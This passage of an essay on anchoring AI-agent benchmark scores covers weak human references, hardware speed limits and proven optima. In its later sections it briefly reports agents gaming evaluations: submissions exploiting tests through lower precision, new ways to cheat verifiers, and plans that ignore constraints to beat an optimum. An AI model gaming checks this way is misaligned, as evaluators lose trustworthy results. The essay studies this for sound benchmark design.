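where "n choose C" is the number of ways to pick C things out of n. With 20 approaches and only one good one, this simplifies to C/20. An expert with time to try three would find it 15% of the time, and an agent that tried 15 would find it 75% of the time.

Experts don't choose at random. They may recognise the best approach immediately, in which case the agent's extra attempts add little. The calculation applies best to problems where even experts can't predict what will work. On those problems, a reference written in an afternoon is likely to be far from the best possible solution.

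A fair test of whether an agent performs above human level would need several experts with the same time, tools and number of attempts as the agent. Without such a test, it is safer to report only which solution the agent beat.

### How a weak reference changes the ranking

Weak references can also affect which agent comes first overall. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks and scores each as the logarithm of the agent's speed-up divided by the logarithm of the reference's speed-up. (AutoLab also halves the result, which doesn't affect the order.) Agent A makes the first program 4 times as fast and the second twice as fast. Agent B makes them 2 and 8 times as fast. The table shows their average scores with three different pairs of references.

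| Speed-ups of the two references | Agent A | Agent B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 16 | (1.00 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.63 | (0.50 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.63 | Tie |
| 16 and 16 | (0.50 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.38 | (0.25 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.50 | B |
| 4 and 64 | (1.00 + 0.17) / 2 = 0.58 | (0.50 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.50 | A |

Each agent's programs are the same in every row. Each doubling of speed on a task adds 0.50 to its score when the reference is 4 (two doublings), but only 0.25 when the reference is 16 (four doublings). Agent A is stronger on the first task, so it benefits when that task has the weaker reference.

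This weighting is reasonable if the references represent equal achievements. A fourfold speed-up on one program may be as hard to achieve as a 16-fold speed-up on another, in which case two doublings on the first program deserve as much credit as four on the second. But the weighting distorts the ranking if the first program's reference is only fourfold because its author stopped early. The scores can't show which of these is the case.

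With AutoLab's published anchors, doubling the speed raises the score about ten times as much on sstable_compaction_rs as on fft_rust.

### Two experts for scaling_law

Xu and colleagues give two pairs of perplexity anchors for scaling_law: about 95 and 23 in the task description, and 25 and 18 in the scoring table. The choice between them changes the scores completely:

| Agent's perplexity (lower is better) | Score with anchors 95 and 23 | Score with anchors 25 and 18 |
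|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 23 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An agent that reaches a perplexity of 23 has matched the expert under the first pair, but has covered less than a third of the distance under the second. The first pair also makes the task nearly useless for comparing good agents, because every perplexity from 30 down to 18 scores between 0.90 and 1.00.

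The published results fit the second pair, 25 and 18, better. Nine of the eleven models had a best score between 0.42 and 1.00, most of them no higher than 0.71. With the second pair, those scores correspond to perplexities between 18 and about 22. With 95 and 23, a score of 0.42 would mean a perplexity of about 65, which is poor for up to 12 hours of training when the expert's recipe reaches 23. This evidence is indirect, so anyone who reruns the task should confirm which pair the released verifier uses before comparing scores.

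If the second pair is right, all nine models beat the expert in the task description, but only Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro reached the level of the expert in the table. Xu and colleagues may have strengthened the anchors without updating the description, though they don't mention doing so.

### An expert who barely beats doing nothing

A reference can be weak even when agents rarely beat it. In data_select_ifeval, where the agent chooses training examples, the expert's reference scored 48% and the baseline scored 38%. No run in June reached 48%, so the reference looks strong.

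Li and colleagues print notes in which DeepSeek V4 Pro reviewed its best attempt at this task. The agent had first tested the model without further training and found that it already obeyed all the instructions in 47.3% of the prompts. Over 15 rounds of experiments, the agent found no selection of training examples that improved on this, and most made the model worse. It finally submitted only eight examples, enough for a single small update. The result matched the original model and scored 0.93.

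The notes are an agent's own account, but their numbers are consistent with the official anchors, since (0.473 − 0.38) / 0.10 is 0.93. If the numbers are right, the expert's selection improved the untrained model by less than one percentage point, or about four prompts out of 541, which is well within the error of the test. Most of the margin between the baseline and the reference therefore seems to come from the harm that the baseline's training does.

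This also affects comparisons between agents. On this task, AIM averaged 0.62 and a rival system, AdaEvolve, averaged 0.83. Choi and colleagues suggest that the task favours AdaEvolve's method of making many small refinements to one program. But these scores correspond to accuracies of about 44% and 46%, both below the untrained model's 47.3%, so AdaEvolve's higher score may only mean that its selections lowered accuracy less.

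### What a beaten reference is still good for

A reference is still useful when agents beat it, because it proves that an improvement over the baseline at least as large as its own is possible. This was one of the main reasons for requiring a reference.

A reference that is not the best solution also leaves the ranking of agents within a task correct, as long as no scores are clipped. In both of AutoLab's main formulas, the reference appears only in the denominator, so changing it multiplies every score on the task by the same number. If the flash_attention reference took 18 milliseconds instead of 100, every score would shrink to 54% of its present value. Claude Opus 4.6 would still rank above Kimi K2.6, with their averages falling from 0.85 to 0.46 and from 0.65 to 0.35, respectively.

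A task can still leave plenty of room to separate strong agents after they beat its reference. On flash_attention, ten models beat the reference, and each model's best score falls between 0.51 and 0.94. Measures that count wins on each task, such as AutoLab's Dominance, depend only on how models rank within each task, so a weak reference can affect them only when clipping turns a win into a tie.

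This defence is strongest for AutoLab's systems and CUDA tasks, where the scale extends well beyond the expert's solution. It doesn't work for vliw_scheduler or the other linear tasks on which agents have reached full marks. It also doesn't justify comparing average scores across tasks, because those averages still depend on how much effort each expert put in.

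## Renewing or replacing the human reference

When agents keep beating a reference solution, the designer can look for a stronger one or tie the top of the scale to something other than one person's work. For programs, the chip's speed limit is an obvious candidate, because no program can finish before the chip has done the necessary arithmetic and moved the necessary data. The reference's margin over the baseline is a lower bound on the headroom, and the hardware limit is an upper bound.

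### Calculating a minimum runtime

Nvidia's *SOL-ExecBench* (March 2026) does this for 235 GPU problems drawn from 124 AI models. SOL stands for "speed of light", an engineering term for the fastest a chip could possibly do a job. A tool called SOLAR runs each problem's PyTorch program once and records every operation and the size of every array. It then rewrites the operations in a standard notation and counts the arithmetic steps and the bytes that have to travel to or from memory. Finally, it divides each count by the chip's peak rate and takes the larger result:

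T_SOL = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes / peak bytes per second)

It takes the larger of the two because a chip can calculate and move data at the same time, so the slower activity sets the limit. The byte count assumes that the program fuses its steps and never sends intermediate results to memory and back.

One of the problems comes from Jamba, a language model. The kernel multiplies two matrices and adds a third array to the result. It moves about 126 megabytes and does 427 operations per byte, or about 54 billion in all. Nvidia's B200 chip can move 8 terabytes per second, so moving the data alone would take 0.016 milliseconds. The paper's bound is 0.06 milliseconds, which implies that arithmetic is the bottleneck and that the peak rate is about 900 trillion operations per second.

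### From the bound to a score

The score also needs a second anchor, which the paper calls the scoring baseline. This is a fast implementation, so it's closer to AutoLab's reference than to its starting code. If T_b is the scoring baseline's runtime and T_k is the agent's, the score is

S = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL))

A kernel as fast as the scoring baseline scores 0.5, one that reaches the bound scores 1, and an incorrect one scores 0. Nvidia keeps the scoring baselines private, so suppose the one for the Jamba kernel takes 0.18 milliseconds:

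| Kernel's runtime | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.30 ms | 0.33 |
| 0.18 ms (scoring baseline) | 0.50 |
| 0.12 ms | 0.67 |
| 0.09 ms | 0.80 |
| 0.06 ms (bound) | 1.00 |

The same time saving raises the score more near the bound. Going from 0.30 to 0.18 milliseconds adds 0.17, while going from 0.18 to 0.06 adds 0.50.

The team tested the scale on solutions written by its own agents. The original PyTorch programs score 0.5, and the agents' median score was 0.732, which corresponds to closing about 63% of the gap between PyTorch's runtime and the bound. Medians ranged from 0.69 for single operations to 0.79 for a set of routines used to run trained language models.

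The paper argues that a speed-up over PyTorch is a poor guide to how much room for improvement is left. It reports that solutions with the same threefold speed-up had closed anywhere from under 0.2 to over 0.8 of the gap to the bound. A single measurement can't produce the lower figure. A kernel that runs in a third of the time has saved two-thirds of the original runtime, and the gap can't be larger than the original runtime, so the kernel must have closed at least two-thirds of the gap. The lower figure might come from averaging, since most problems have about 16 input sizes and one very large speed-up can raise the average speed-up even if the other sizes barely improve.

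The argument still holds if we ask how much faster the kernel could become. Suppose two kernels both go from 3 milliseconds to 1, but have different bounds:

| | Bound of 0.9 ms | Bound of 0.05 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap closed | 95% | 68% |
| Score, with PyTorch at 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Further speed-up the bound allows | 1.1-fold | 20-fold |

The speed-up over PyTorch is threefold in both cases, so it does not show the difference in the last row. The score shows some of it, but a kernel that might still become 20 times as fast gets a respectable 0.76. The paper mentions solutions that are ten times as fast as PyTorch but still more than ten times slower than the bound. Its formula gives such solutions at least 0.91 when PyTorch is at 0.5. Designers who use this score should therefore also publish each runtime divided by its bound.

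The team also reports a correlation of 0.98 between the score and the share of the gap closed. This only weakly supports the score, because with PyTorch at 0.5 the score equals 1 / (2 − share), so the two had to correlate closely.

### Bounds that are too low or too high

A bound can be too low for any real program to reach. It assumes that the chip runs at its peak rate throughout, but chips slow down when they get too hot or draw too much power. The fast memory on the chip is also small, so a program may have to read the same data several times. SOLAR can account for these repeated reads with a method called Orojenesis, which calculates how much extra data a program must move with a given amount of that memory.

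The calculated bound is also too low for very short jobs, because it leaves out the time needed to start a kernel. If starting any kernel takes 5 microseconds and the bound is 1 microsecond, even a perfect kernel will take about six times as long as the bound.

A loose bound makes the remaining headroom look larger than it is. If the best possible Jamba kernel takes 0.09 milliseconds, nobody can score higher than 0.80 in the example above, and the missing 0.20 is not room for improvement. For the same reason, we can't infer from the median of 0.732 how much faster the agents' kernels could become.

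A bound can also be too high, so that a legitimate program beats it. SOLAR uses the sizes of arrays but not their contents, so it misses savings such as those available when most of the numbers are zero. It also counts the operations in the program it receives, and a better algorithm may need far fewer. On AutoLab's fft_rust, a bound based on computing the transform directly would be about 11 milliseconds for a processor that does 100 billion multiplications per second, but the expert's reference takes 1 millisecond.

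When a result falls below the bound, the SOL-ExecBench team checks the calculation and inspects the submission for cheating. A designer adding a bound to an older task would have to start from the best known algorithm, which takes some of the same expertise as writing a reference.

### Software anchors drift

*CANN BENCH* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for Huawei's Ascend 910B2, an AI processor. It sets the existing software at 0.5 and a hardware limit at 1. The benchmark has 53 operations and 1,060 test cases.

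Their limit uses a more detailed description of the chip. Six of its units can work at the same time, including one for matrix arithmetic, one for other arithmetic and several for moving data. For any way of dividing the work, the slowest unit determines the runtime. The limit is the shortest such runtime across the divisions that fit in the chip's memory. Moving data is the bottleneck in 63% of the test cases.

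Like the SOL-ExecBench team, Gao and colleagues want a reference point that doesn't shift with each software release. In their example, a kernel that was twice as fast as last quarter's software is only 1.4 times as fast as the new version. The hardware limit stays the same until the chip changes.

However, a fixed limit keeps only the top of the scale constant. Suppose the limit is 1 millisecond and an agent's kernel takes 2. The kernel scores 0.75 when the software takes 4 milliseconds, but 0.64 after an update cuts the software's time to 2.8.

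Performance also makes up only half of an operation's score, and the other half is for code that compiles and gives correct results. A correct kernel that matches the existing software gets 75 out of 100. Gao and colleagues haven't published any agent results, so we don't know how close agents can get to these limits.

### Proven and best-known optima

For some puzzles, a short calculation gives a bound, such as the minimum of 1,000 cycles in AutoLab's vliw_scheduler. If that minimum were the top of the scale, matching the 1,300-cycle reference would score 0.90 instead of 1.00, and scores could separate the agents that reached 1,300 cycles from any that used fewer.

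The best known solution is a weaker reference than a proven optimum. AutoLab's 60-comparator sorting network for 16 inputs is an example. Researchers have proved that 12 inputs need 39 comparators and that each of the next four inputs adds at least four more, so a 16-input network needs at least 55. Nobody knows whether one with 55 to 59 exists.

Four of the eleven models in AutoLab's main comparison reached 60 in their best run. A network with 59 would be a mathematical discovery, but AutoLab would score it 1.00, the same as a copy of the published network. Without clipping, it would score 1.05. Designers should therefore say whether an optimum is proven or only the best known, and leave room for higher scores if it isn't proven.

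*Opti-Agent-Bench* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has twelve business planning tasks, each with a mathematical model that experts have verified and a known optimal or near-optimal solution. The verifier checks that the agent's plan obeys the model's constraints, then compares the plan's value with that of the best known solution.

The first of these checks is essential because an agent can appear to beat the optimum by solving an easier problem. In one task, the agent schedules the cutting of customers' orders from rolls of material. The workshop normally holds three rolls at a time, and fetching another from storage takes 30 minutes. An agent that overlooked the three-roll limit could keep every roll in the workshop and report fewer trips than the optimal schedule needs.

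The same task shows how an optimum can be unfair. Orders arrive throughout the day, and the agent can't see future ones. If the designer calculated the optimum from the whole day's orders, even the best possible agent might not match it.

Problem size is another limitation, because optimisation software can often prove that a solution to a small problem is the best but may find only a good solution to a large one. Fu and colleagues provide small, medium and large versions of each task, so a designer could use a proven optimum for the small version and a best-known solution for the large one.

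### Many humans instead of one

ALE-Bench takes its tasks from past contests on AtCoder, a Japanese programming site, so it can compare an agent with many human entrants instead of relying on one person's solution. It finds where the agent's result would have ranked among the entrants and converts that rank into a rating on the site's scale. Readers can then tell whether an agent beat the typical entrant or nearly everyone.

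An agent's rank in a contest still depends on who entered and how long they had. Rank also stops being informative once the agent comes first, because it doesn't show the size of the lead.

Most tasks have no contest to draw on, but a designer can ask several experts to each write a reference independently. If an agent and the experts are equally good and each produces one solution, the agent has a 50% chance of beating a single expert but only about a 17% chance of beating all five. Beating the best of five is therefore much stronger evidence that the agent is better, although five references take five times as much expert work.

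A designer who can obtain five references should publish all five, because the spread between them would show how much the anchor depends on the choice of expert.

### Letting agents write the reference

Agents can produce new references much more cheaply than experts can. SOL-ExecBench created its scoring baselines this way. Several agents worked on each problem independently with a fixed budget of time and money. After each round, the next group of agents received all the valid solutions and could build on any of them. The fastest valid solution at the end became the scoring baseline.

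These agents could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages. Submissions can also use lower-level GPU code, which leaves them some room to improve on the scoring baselines. The team plans to replace a scoring baseline when someone finds a faster solution.

Agents' solutions need careful checking before they become new scoring baselines, so a person reviews each one first. The team rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total, for breaking the rules or exploiting the test, most often by doing the arithmetic at a lower precision than the task required. If one of these had become the baseline, an honest agent might have been unable to match it.

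There is also a less visible risk if all the references come from one family of models. Suppose models from family F are good at the first of two kernels and models from family G are good at the second. The bound for both kernels is 1 millisecond. An earlier F model wrote the references, which take 2 and 4 milliseconds. The table scores a new model from each family with the SOL-ExecBench formula:

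| | First kernel | Second kernel | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, from an earlier F model | 2 ms | 4 ms | 0.50 |
| New F model | 1.5 ms (0.67) | 2.5 ms (0.67) | 0.67 |
| New G model | 2.5 ms (0.40) | 1.5 ms (0.86) | 0.63 |

The two new models are equally good overall, since each has one kernel that runs in 1.5 milliseconds and one that runs in 2.5. F comes first only because its predecessor wrote the references. If an earlier G model had written them instead, with running times of 4 and 2 milliseconds, G would win by the same amount.

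Designers can reduce this bias by collecting solutions from people and from several model families, then keeping the fastest for each task. They should also record which model wrote each reference. Even when the human solution is no longer an anchor, it can stay on the scale as a labelled point so that readers can see when an agent passes it.

### Why model-development tasks have no hardware bound

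A chip's peak speed limits how much training an agent can do, but it doesn't determine how good the trained model will be. In scaling_law, the agent has 12 hours on an Nvidia H100, which can do about 10^15 operations per second at the precision normally used for training. That allows about 4.3 × 10^19 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). The reference model in the task description has about 179 million parameters, so the agent could train a model of that size on at most 40 billion tokens, or about 340 passes through the 118-million-token training text.

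We can't calculate the best possible perplexity from these numbers, because it depends on the network's design, the training settings and how predictable the test text is. We can find out how predictable ordinary prose is only by building models that predict it better. Researchers have fitted curves that forecast a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data, but each curve describes a particular recipe, and the agent's task is to find a better recipe.

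AutoLab's llm_online_serving is an exception. Its model stays fixed, so a designer could estimate a hardware limit much as they would for a kernel.

For the other model-development tasks, the best available anchor is the best result anyone has obtained within the task's budget, averaged over several training runs. The candidates should include very simple solutions, such as the untrained model in data_select_ifeval. Even then, a best-known result doesn't show how much better a model could be.

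### Scales without a top

A benchmark may not need a new reference when agents beat the old one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argues in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) that optimisation benchmarks need not count as saturated when agents reach the human level. Its examples are PostTrainBench, ALE-Bench and AlgoTune, which measures how much agents can speed up numerical programs. On PostTrainBench, Epoch AI sees no reason to stop at the official models' average.

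This is convincing for tasks with plenty of headroom. An agent that makes a program twice as fast has done something useful, whether or not it had already beaten a person.

An open scale doesn't create headroom, though. If 60 comparators is the minimum for 16 inputs, the best agents will all stop at 60, however high the scale goes. This would look the same as agents failing to find a smaller network that exists. As the human result falls further behind, we also learn less about people from comparing agents with each other.

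### Changing the anchors without losing old results

Replacing a reference changes the meaning of every score on that task, so the benchmark needs a new version number. Other changes can have the same effect. Xu and colleagues patch a verifier when they discover a new way to cheat it, and a solution that scored well before the patch may score zero afterwards. Gao and colleagues store each software baseline with its task under version control and plan to release a tool that remeasures the baselines after a software update.

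Raw measurements let a team rescore old runs. The SOL-ExecBench test program reports runtimes in milliseconds, and the team later calculates scores from them using the scoring baselines for a given release. When a baseline changes, the team can apply the same formula to the old runtimes. Outsiders can't do this while the scoring baselines are private, but they can still compare a runtime with its bound.

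Clipped scores can't be converted in this way. Suppose two runs on AutoLab's regex_engine took 91 and 45 milliseconds and both scored 1.00. If the designer adopts the 91-millisecond program as the new reference, the runs should score 0.50 and 0.63 on the logarithmic scale, but nobody could calculate those scores from the old ones.

The same problem makes it harder to find a new reference. On multilingual_ocr, three models had a best score of 1.00, which means a character error rate of 0.32 or lower. Any of them might have found a far better recipe than the expert's, but the published scores don't show which recipe to adopt.

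Because runtimes depend on the machine, designers should keep every submitted program as well as its runtime. When the hardware changes, they can rerun the old programs and see whether the agents' ranking has changed.

Uncapped scores preserve more information, but they can let one task dominate an average. With AutoLab's linear formula and no cap, an error-free result on multilingual_ocr would score 1.8, while a perfect result on data_select_ifeval would score 6.2 because its margin is narrow. A sensible compromise is to cap each task's score for the overall average and publish the uncapped scores task by task.

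The hardware formula needs extra care when scores go above 1. Gao and colleagues leave the score uncapped and review any case where a kernel runs faster than the limit. If the limit is 1 millisecond and the existing software takes 1.5, a kernel measured at 0.6 milliseconds scores 5. At 0.5 milliseconds, the formula divides by zero, and at 0.4 the score is −5. When a kernel's measured time is below the limit, it is safer to report only the runtime until someone finds out whether the limit, the measurement or the kernel is at fault.
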